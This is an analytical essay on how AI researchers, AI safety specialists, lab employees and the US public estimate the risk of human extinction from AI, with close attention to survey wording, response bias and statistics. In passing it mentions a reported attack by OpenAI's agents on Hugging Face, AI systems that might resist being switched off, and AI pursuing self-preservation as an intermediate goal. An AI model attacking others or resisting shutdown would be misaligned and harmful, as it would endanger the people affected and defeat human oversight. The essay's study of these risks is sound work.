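In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. This is compatible with the high odds of catastrophe because each person divided 100% among the five outcomes. For example, a researcher might give 20% to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 12% to a bad one and 8% to an extremely bad one. She thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one (60% against 20%), but still gives an 8% chance to something like human extinction.

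Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. That is about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48). In total, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, so more than half of that group were optimists on balance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least 5%.

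Other answers suggest that the respondents took the risk seriously but didn't regard it as an emergency. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts also asked about a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% called this very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

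Researchers also tended to attribute other people's concerns about AI to misunderstanding, even though their own median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, 44% said to a large extent and another 11% said almost entirely. The question didn't specify which people or which risks, so a respondent could have been thinking of films about killer robots. Still, the result counts against the idea that researchers are trying to alarm a complacent public.

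### Changes since 2016

Researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

Between 2022 and 2023, published AI researchers seemed to become less alarmed, even though they came to expect advanced AI much sooner. The mean probability they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

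AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The extinction figures below come from press reports, not from the paper. The fullest report is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It says AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 replied, and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

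Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the extinction question. Across all three versions, the 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%. Of these answers, 51% were 10% or more, and 26% were 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives a median of 10%, with a mean of 18%.

The median doubled in 14 months, again mostly because answers cluster at round numbers. When the three versions from 2023 are combined in the same way, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. The rise in that share to 51% was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean for the general version rose by only two percentage points. Some of that rise could also come from a change in who replied, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

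VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes a 2023 finding that one in ten participants put at least 25% on outcomes in the range of human extinction. That figure seems to come from the five-outcome question, which produces lower answers, so comparing it with the 26% from 2024 could wrongly suggest that the most worried group more than doubled.

Researchers also did not become much keener to slow AI down. AI Impacts asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace, and in 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% did. But the share of all respondents who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

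Catastrophe again ranked below nearer dangers when researchers in the 2024 survey rated their concern instead of giving probabilities. Eighty-three percent thought that false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Those two shares are still far above the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their one greatest worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but respondents to the 2024 survey could express concern about every item on the list without choosing between them.

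Even the newer answers predate the events of 2026, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Cybernews polled published researchers in October 2026, but the poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had only 103 respondents and used verbal scales instead of percentages.

### Objections to the questions

Katja Grace, who leads the series, answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) and concedes most about what the respondents had in mind. The general version of the question doesn't specify a mechanism, so one person may imagine a machine that escapes human control and another a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. It doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment either. Grace says she chose the broad wording to include any scenario that was effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survived.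 But she accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and she thinks it may be a small part because some respondents wrote comments about other risks. She also accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The control version does describe a mechanism, but only in outline. In another 2023 question, relevant to the usual story of an AI that seizes power, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. That is consistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe, which requires no more than a modest chance of such behaviour, but it suggests that some of the respondents based their 5% on another scenario.

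A different complaint, made in Scientific American, is that the survey steers people towards the idea of extinction by asking about it. The magazine also connects the concern about extinction with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest benefit and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

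In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The five-outcome question, which mentions extinction only as an example of the last outcome, had the same median as the general version, so the general version's framing probably didn't produce the 5% median. But the five-outcome question had a much lower mean, so asking directly about extinction may well lead people who are already worried to give higher answers.

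These researchers' answers are sensitive to wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be possible, and asked others when every occupation could be automated. The two events are nearly the same, yet respondents gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict advanced AI, counts such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. The 69-year difference is a good reason not to treat the 5% as precise.

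Some critics suspect that people who answer "5%" really mean something far smaller, such as one in a million, and pick 5 because it feels like a small number. Grace finds this unlikely, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. The theory also doesn't easily explain the many answers of 10% and above, since it is hard to believe that people who entered 50% meant a tiny chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had had more time to correct such a mistake, but their answers were similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who hadn't.

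Grace largely agrees with the more basic objection that AI researchers have no reliable way to predict any of this. She calls their answers rough estimates, but defends the survey because the answers disprove something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The answers are still enough for comparing researchers with the public, because that comparison depends on what researchers believe, whether or not they are right.

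### The people who didn't reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the profession's alarm.

AI Impacts tried to prevent nonresponse bias by offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and by describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Few people quit after starting. AI Impacts gave each version of the extinction question to a random part of the sample, so each version had few answers (the general version had 149 in 2022). Some critics wrongly concluded that the other respondents had skipped the question. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions.

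Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Most of the characteristics they compared had no clear relation to how people answered the questions about HLMI. Public profiles show where people work and how often others cite them, but not how worried they are about AI, so the comparison can't show whether worry affected who replied.

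In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the survey's results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the effect of a strong response bias, with worried researchers three times as likely to reply as the rest. If 180 of 1,000 researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and 30% of those 180 reply but only 10% of the other 820 do, there will be 54 worried respondents and 82 others. About 40% of respondents will then be worried, compared with 18% of all the researchers. Christiano rounded the 18% to 20% and called the change from 40% a significant revision.

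A much weaker response bias could mean that the true median is below 5%. In the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave it less. If the first group were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the second (58 ÷ 42), most researchers in the profession as a whole would give a probability below 5%.

The best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at them separately, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Worry about AI can hardly have drawn these people to the survey, so the 5% doesn't depend on people with a strong interest in the subject.

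This check can't detect people who stayed away because they disapproved of the survey or thought the subject silly. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers are too few to show how common that motive is.

Other biases may work in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply in 2023, but those who replied had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This bias would remain even if everyone replied, because people who expect little good from AI are less likely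 to make a career of it.

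## How the answer depends on which experts are asked

AI safety specialists, who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, give much higher odds of one than other AI researchers do. They are a small group, and people who already expect a catastrophe have a reason to join it. Employees of the leading AI companies have also issued warnings, some very stark. News reports tend to call all of these people "AI researchers" or "experts", so readers can easily mistake one group's answer for another's.

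### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, surveyed the expected attendees. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

The 59 people who let the organisers share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them answered 70% or higher. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer among published AI researchers in 2023.

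The question differed from the one AI Impacts asks. It didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover dangers such as nuclear war, which should make them higher. But it had a deadline of 2100, which should make them lower. The 25% also partly reflects outcomes short of extinction, since one respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Still, the gap between 25% and 5% is so wide that it is almost certainly due in part to who was answering.

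The organisers invited these people because of their work on existential risk, and the invitees then chose whether to come, answer the survey and let others see their answers. Few people take up this work unless they already think the risk is high. The organisers said that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

One critic went further and complained that the organisers had partly chosen people who shared a particular set of views, given them essays promoting some of those views, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Another critic thought the summit didn't represent every school of thought on AI risk and said it might miss campaigners for a pause in AI development. Those campaigners would presumably have given higher figures, so the 25% may not be typical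 of safety specialists either. But an earlier survey of technical safety and strategy researchers, some of them at OpenAI, found similar medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions about existential risk from AI.

### Do the worried know more?

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from that fellowship.

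Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
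| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

("Human-level AI" stands here for the survey's "AGI", which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

The safety researchers strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, while the academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing. But safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, or about ten people at most. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, since their averages are all multiples of one-seventh.

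Respondents outside safety research weren't dismissive of catastrophic risks. Across all groups, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a real danger can still be exaggerated.

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser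 and better informed.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. Others had heard of it without knowing much about it, so the paper's summary is mistaken in saying that only 21% had heard of it.

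These figures are easy to overinterpret. The respondents didn't know all the standard vocabulary of machine learning either, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

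Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The contrast was sharper on whether people can always turn AI off. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can, compared with 41% of the others.

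Field suggests that researchers who are sceptical about catastrophe may be so more because they are unfamiliar with safety research than because they disagree with it. On this view, safety specialists are worried because they know more, and other researchers would become more worried if they learned why a machine might resist being switched off.

But the figures would look the same if worry led people to learn the terms. A student who already fears a catastrophe may read about AI safety, join a fellowship and pick up the vocabulary there, while one who thinks the fear is silly may never open the papers. The safety researchers in the survey know the terms because of their jobs, and they are also very concerned. In a sample this size, even seven such people could produce a good part of a correlation this weak.

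A small experiment within the survey bears on whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one about AI by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Respondents who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

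That is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, and years of study might persuade people who aren't persuaded by a short extract. A better test would measure people's concern before they learned about AI safety and again some years later.

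If knowledge raises concern, the safety leaders' 25% estimate deserves extra weight because it is better informed. But if people acquire the knowledge because they were already concerned, the 25% mostly reflects who chose the job. Either way, the specialists are unlike most AI researchers, so their answers can't show how alarmed the profession is.

### What the letter from laboratory staff can show

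Employees of the leading AI companies know the newest systems best. Much of what outsiders know about their fears comes from public statements, such as the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter warned of a "real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But it only asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this was a call to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter didn't estimate the probability of catastrophe.

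Unlike a survey, a list of signatures records only the people who said yes. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. To turn the 533 into a rate, one would need to know how many Anthropic employees saw the letter and decided not to sign. 533 signatures would be a majority of a company of 1,000 people but only about one in twenty at a company of 10,000. The signatories also included people who were not researchers, such as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

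Even a complete count would not measure how alarmed the signatories were, because every signature counts the same. Seventy of them left comments, which differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depends on slowing it down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down later. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely ones, though he took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

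Employees who signed weren't necessarily defying their employers either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). With their employers' leaders supporting the letter, mildly concerned employees could sign at little risk to themselves. Some very alarmed employees, however, may have refused to sign because its demands were so modest.

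### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Both men had signed the July letter, so a signatory's views can be much stronger than the letter's text.

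Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so Coxon's decision is good evidence that he meant what he said. He worked on building models, so this kind of alarm isn't confined to safety teams. But neither one resignation nor the number of people who stay can show how common the alarm is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but told an interviewer that he would leave only if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

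That interview is part of a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research featuring 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Another interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, likened the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were over-represented.

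Some insiders have also described what their colleagues think. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the stakes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone, quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

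These are the closest things to a rate in the warnings, and they are some evidence, since these people know their workplaces. But "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and someone who believes that AI "could" kill everyone might put the chance at 1% or at 50%. People also talk most with colleagues who share their interests, so a member of a safety team may overestimate how common the team's views are elsewhere in the company.

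Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, made a more definite but conditional prediction. He wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, and most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which quotes him, adds that when people in AI labs give a 10% chance of doom, they can simply mean that they are enormously uncertain. Hubinger's "more than 10%" may therefore be less calculated than it sounds.

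Some outsiders doubted the motives behind the warnings. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messages could be marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt, and it is hard to see what he would gain from one after resigning. Security experts were calmer, telling Peter Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

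### How 5% of a field can dominate the debate

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 50 are safety specialists whose median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 25%. The other 950 have a median estimate of 5%.

Suppose that, of those 950, 400 answer below 5%, 150 answer exactly 5% and 400 answer above 5%, and that all 50 specialists answer above 5%. If all 1,000 answers are listed from lowest to highest, the answers of 5% fill places 401 to 550. The median falls between the 500th and 501st answers, so it is still 5%, and it would be 5% even if every specialist had answered 99%.

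The specialists could raise the median if very few people answered exactly 5%. The mean always moves, but not by much. If the specialists' mean is 34% and everyone else's is 16%, which is close to what the real surveys found, the mean for the whole field is

0.05 × 34 + 0.95 × 16 = 16.9%.

The researchers heard in public debate can be quite unrepresentative of the field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them specialists. Half of the specialists talk about catastrophe in public, because it is their job, while only one in 100 of the other researchers does. The public then hears from 25 specialists and about 10 other researchers, so about 70% of the researchers it hears from belong to a group that makes up 5% of the field.

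The news media and social media then select again. People viewed Hubinger's post more than 10 million times. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has little reason to announce it, and few people would share the post if she did. Famous sceptics such as Yann LeCun also get attention, so the public may well hear from both extremes but very little from the researchers in between. Everyone in the example could be honest, and a newspaper reader would still get the wrong idea of what most researchers think.

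### Which researchers to compare with the public

A good opinion poll selects people without regard to their views on AI, so a fair comparison requires researchers selected the same way. The surveys of published AI researchers by AI Impacts and by O'Donovan and colleagues come closest, since they chose people who had written papers. Their low response rates are a serious weakness, but the researchers who didn't reply at least had a chance to take part. Field's academics came from a similar list, but there were too few of them to represent the profession. The experts in the American survey by McClain and colleagues can represent a broader group than AI researchers.

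The attendees of the 2026 summit are an imperfect sample of leaders in AI safety and related work, and they can't represent any broader group. They would be best compared with members of the public who are concerned enough about catastrophe to spend a weekend at a meeting on it, and those people would probably also give high estimates of the risk.

A survey of a random sample of laboratory employees would provide a useful comparison. Published researchers are a poor substitute, because many have never worked on the most advanced systems, and those in industry were less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has opened an anonymous survey to all employees of six leading laboratories and plans to publish a report. Because employees choose whether to take part, the respondents, like the letter's signatories, may not be representative.

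It is also hard to tell whether opinion has changed if we don't know who answered each survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace. Researchers may have become much more cautious since then, but the gap could also come from differences in the questions or in the kinds of researchers surveyed.

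The public's estimate should be compared with the median among published AI researchers, which was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, rather than with the safety leaders' 25%, because most AI researchers don't specialise in safety. One can reasonably argue that safety specialists' forecasts deserve more trust because they have thought hardest about how AI might escape human control, but that argument is about whose forecast to trust, not how alarmed AI researchers are.

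## What polls of the public find

Most polls about AI catastrophe ask people how worried they are or have them choose from phrases such as "somewhat likely". Few ask for a percentage, as AI Impacts did when it surveyed researchers. Depending on the question, from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters of Americans seem to fear or expect human extinction from AI.

### Worry

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans about AI and extinction since 2023. In early April of that year, it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

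Just before this, respondents had answered a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI, which could have made them more worried. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a more careful survey of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity, as 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, 18% very and 28% somewhat. The question about profound risks therefore probably didn't produce the first 46%, although YouGov made several changes at once and some of their effects could have cancelled out.

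AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were concerned about a world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI.

Before YouGov named any causes, only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. This is odd, because anyone worried that AI will cause it should also be worried about it in general. YouGov's explanation is that people are more likely to say they are concerned when a possible cause is named. If so, some of the concern about AI in these polls comes from naming AI in the question.

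The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of US adults published on 30 September 2026. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The total of 73% is far above YouGov's 46%, but the wording is much weaker. Someone can believe that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival and still be fairly sure that humanity will survive. The share who were very concerned was about twice as high as in 2023, but it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to the wording.

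Many of the 73% may have been thinking of people using AI to do harm rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. It found that most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Researchers seem to have similar priorities, since malicious use and misuse were the two most common worries in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

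### Do people who know AI better worry less?

Polls of the public also offer a rough test of the expert–lay gap, because some members of the public know more about AI than others. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people calmer.

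MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar result from a survey of 1,110 US adults taken between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Overall, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In March 2026, YouGov asked about extinction caused by "a technology", without naming AI, and found almost no difference in concern between people who had ever worked in the technology industry (43%) and all Americans (41%).

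Age could explain much of this. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over, and younger people probably use AI more. Using a chatbot or claiming to know a great deal about AI also doesn't make someone an expert. Still, there is no sign that members of the public who do either are less afraid of AI.

### Likelihood in words

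Several polls have asked Americans how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how great the risk is, without asking for a number. YouGov did so in its second poll of April 2023. Yahoo News and YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument polled voters in May and June 2026, as Jain reported.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results, which have a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In the most recent poll, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes that poll.

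| Date | Event | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely | YouGov |
| October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| September 2026 | Advanced AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | The Express Tribune |
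| October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk | ABC News |

The figures go from 53% to 27%, then to 63% (if all three of Public First's answers count) and then to 33%, within about a year. Opinion can't have changed that much that often. The questions differ in what they call the event, and "destroying humanity" could suggest a ruined civilisation as well as an extinct species. They also differ in how much risk a respondent has to see to be counted.

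Politico itself summarised its poll by saying that 63% of Americans think AI "could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That total includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Without them, 37% remain, which is close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in the October poll. ("High" may cover two answers there, since iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report, refers to "high or very high" risks.)

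The October poll also has a better sample than most. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Ipsos used a probability-based panel, meaning it picked people at random and invited them. YouGov's 2023 panel consisted of volunteers. The two polls are worded very differently, so their close agreement may be partly luck, but "about a third of Americans see a large risk" is a fair summary of both.

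In a Public First poll, 17% of Americans said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the share was the same among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and people who had voted for Kamala Harris. The 17% figure is hard to interpret because people don't always use these scales literally. In YouGov's 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out the human race.

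In the October poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) or greater economic inequality (54%). Extinction also ranked below more immediate dangers in the surveys of researchers.

### Likelihood as a percentage

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

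These figures come from 2,407 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies. Because Prolific users aren't typical Americans, Rethink Priorities worked out how answers varied with characteristics such as age, education and party, then used the make-up of the US population to estimate what the whole country would have said. This can correct for having too many graduates in the sample, for instance, but not for any difference between graduates who join such websites and those who don't.

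The median, the mean and the most common answer are so far apart because many people answered close to zero while others gave very high figures. By the same arithmetic as for the researchers, the lower half contributed at most 7.5 of the mean's 26 points, so the average answer in the upper half was at least

18.5 ÷ 0.5 = 37%.

For published AI researchers, the equivalent figure was about 27%.

The public's figures were all higher than the AI researchers', so these percentages don't show that researchers were more alarmed in 2023. Four months after the public was polled, the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, even though their question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline.

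Rethink Priorities gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on its numbers. People may not understand what the probabilities they give imply, and their answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier survey, it offered verbal answers instead of probabilities, and an estimated 66% of Americans said that extinction from AI was "not at all likely". That is hard to reconcile with a median of 15%, or with YouGov's finding in April 2023 that 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely.

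The June survey also found that 59% of Americans agreed with a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Any respondents who read the statement before choosing a percentage may have chosen a higher one as a result.

A high percentage didn't necessarily mean that people worried much. In the same survey, 68% said they worried "only a little bit" or less about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

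The public's median estimate of 15% is now more than three years old. The polls by Quinnipiac, Public First and Ipsos in autumn 2026 asked about the danger in words rather than percentages, so they can't show whether the median has changed.

### Why "73% concerned" can't be compared with "a median of 5%"

Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of people who said they were very or somewhat concerned, however likely they thought the danger was. The researchers' 5% is the median of their probability estimates, which doesn't measure how worried they were. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the public is about fifteen times as alarmed.

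A group that thinks extinction from AI is less likely can still have a larger share of people who say they are concerned about it. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and 73 of them find that worrying because everybody would die. A pollster would report that 73% of the town is concerned, while its median probability is 1%. In a second town, everyone puts the chance at 30%, but only 40% say they are concerned, because most people feel they can't do anything about it and have stopped worrying.

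Researchers' answers also depend on whether they are asked about concern or probability. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 46% said that one scenario about powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. The first figure is a share of respondents and the second is an estimate of risk, so comparing one group's level of concern with another group's probability estimate doesn't show which group is more alarmed.

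In 2023, 47% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. The median US adult in Rethink Priorities' poll gave extinction a probability of 15%, so about half or more gave it at least 10%. By the share above this same cut-off, the public was at least as alarmed as the researchers, but not fifteen times as alarmed.

Turning verbal answers into probabilities is much less reliable, as Public First's results show. 63% saw at least a moderate risk. If the other 37% all saw a lower risk, the median respondent chose "moderate". The public's median would then be twice the 5% that researchers gave in 2023 if people mean 10% by "moderate", but less than half of it if they mean 2%.

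The mean depends mostly on the people who said "almost certain". If they meant 95%, they would produce a mean of

0.17 × 95 = 16%

even if everyone else in the country put the chance at zero. That is the same as the researchers' mean in 2023. But if they were only expressing a strong dislike of AI, the public's mean could be much lower.

### Changes since 2023

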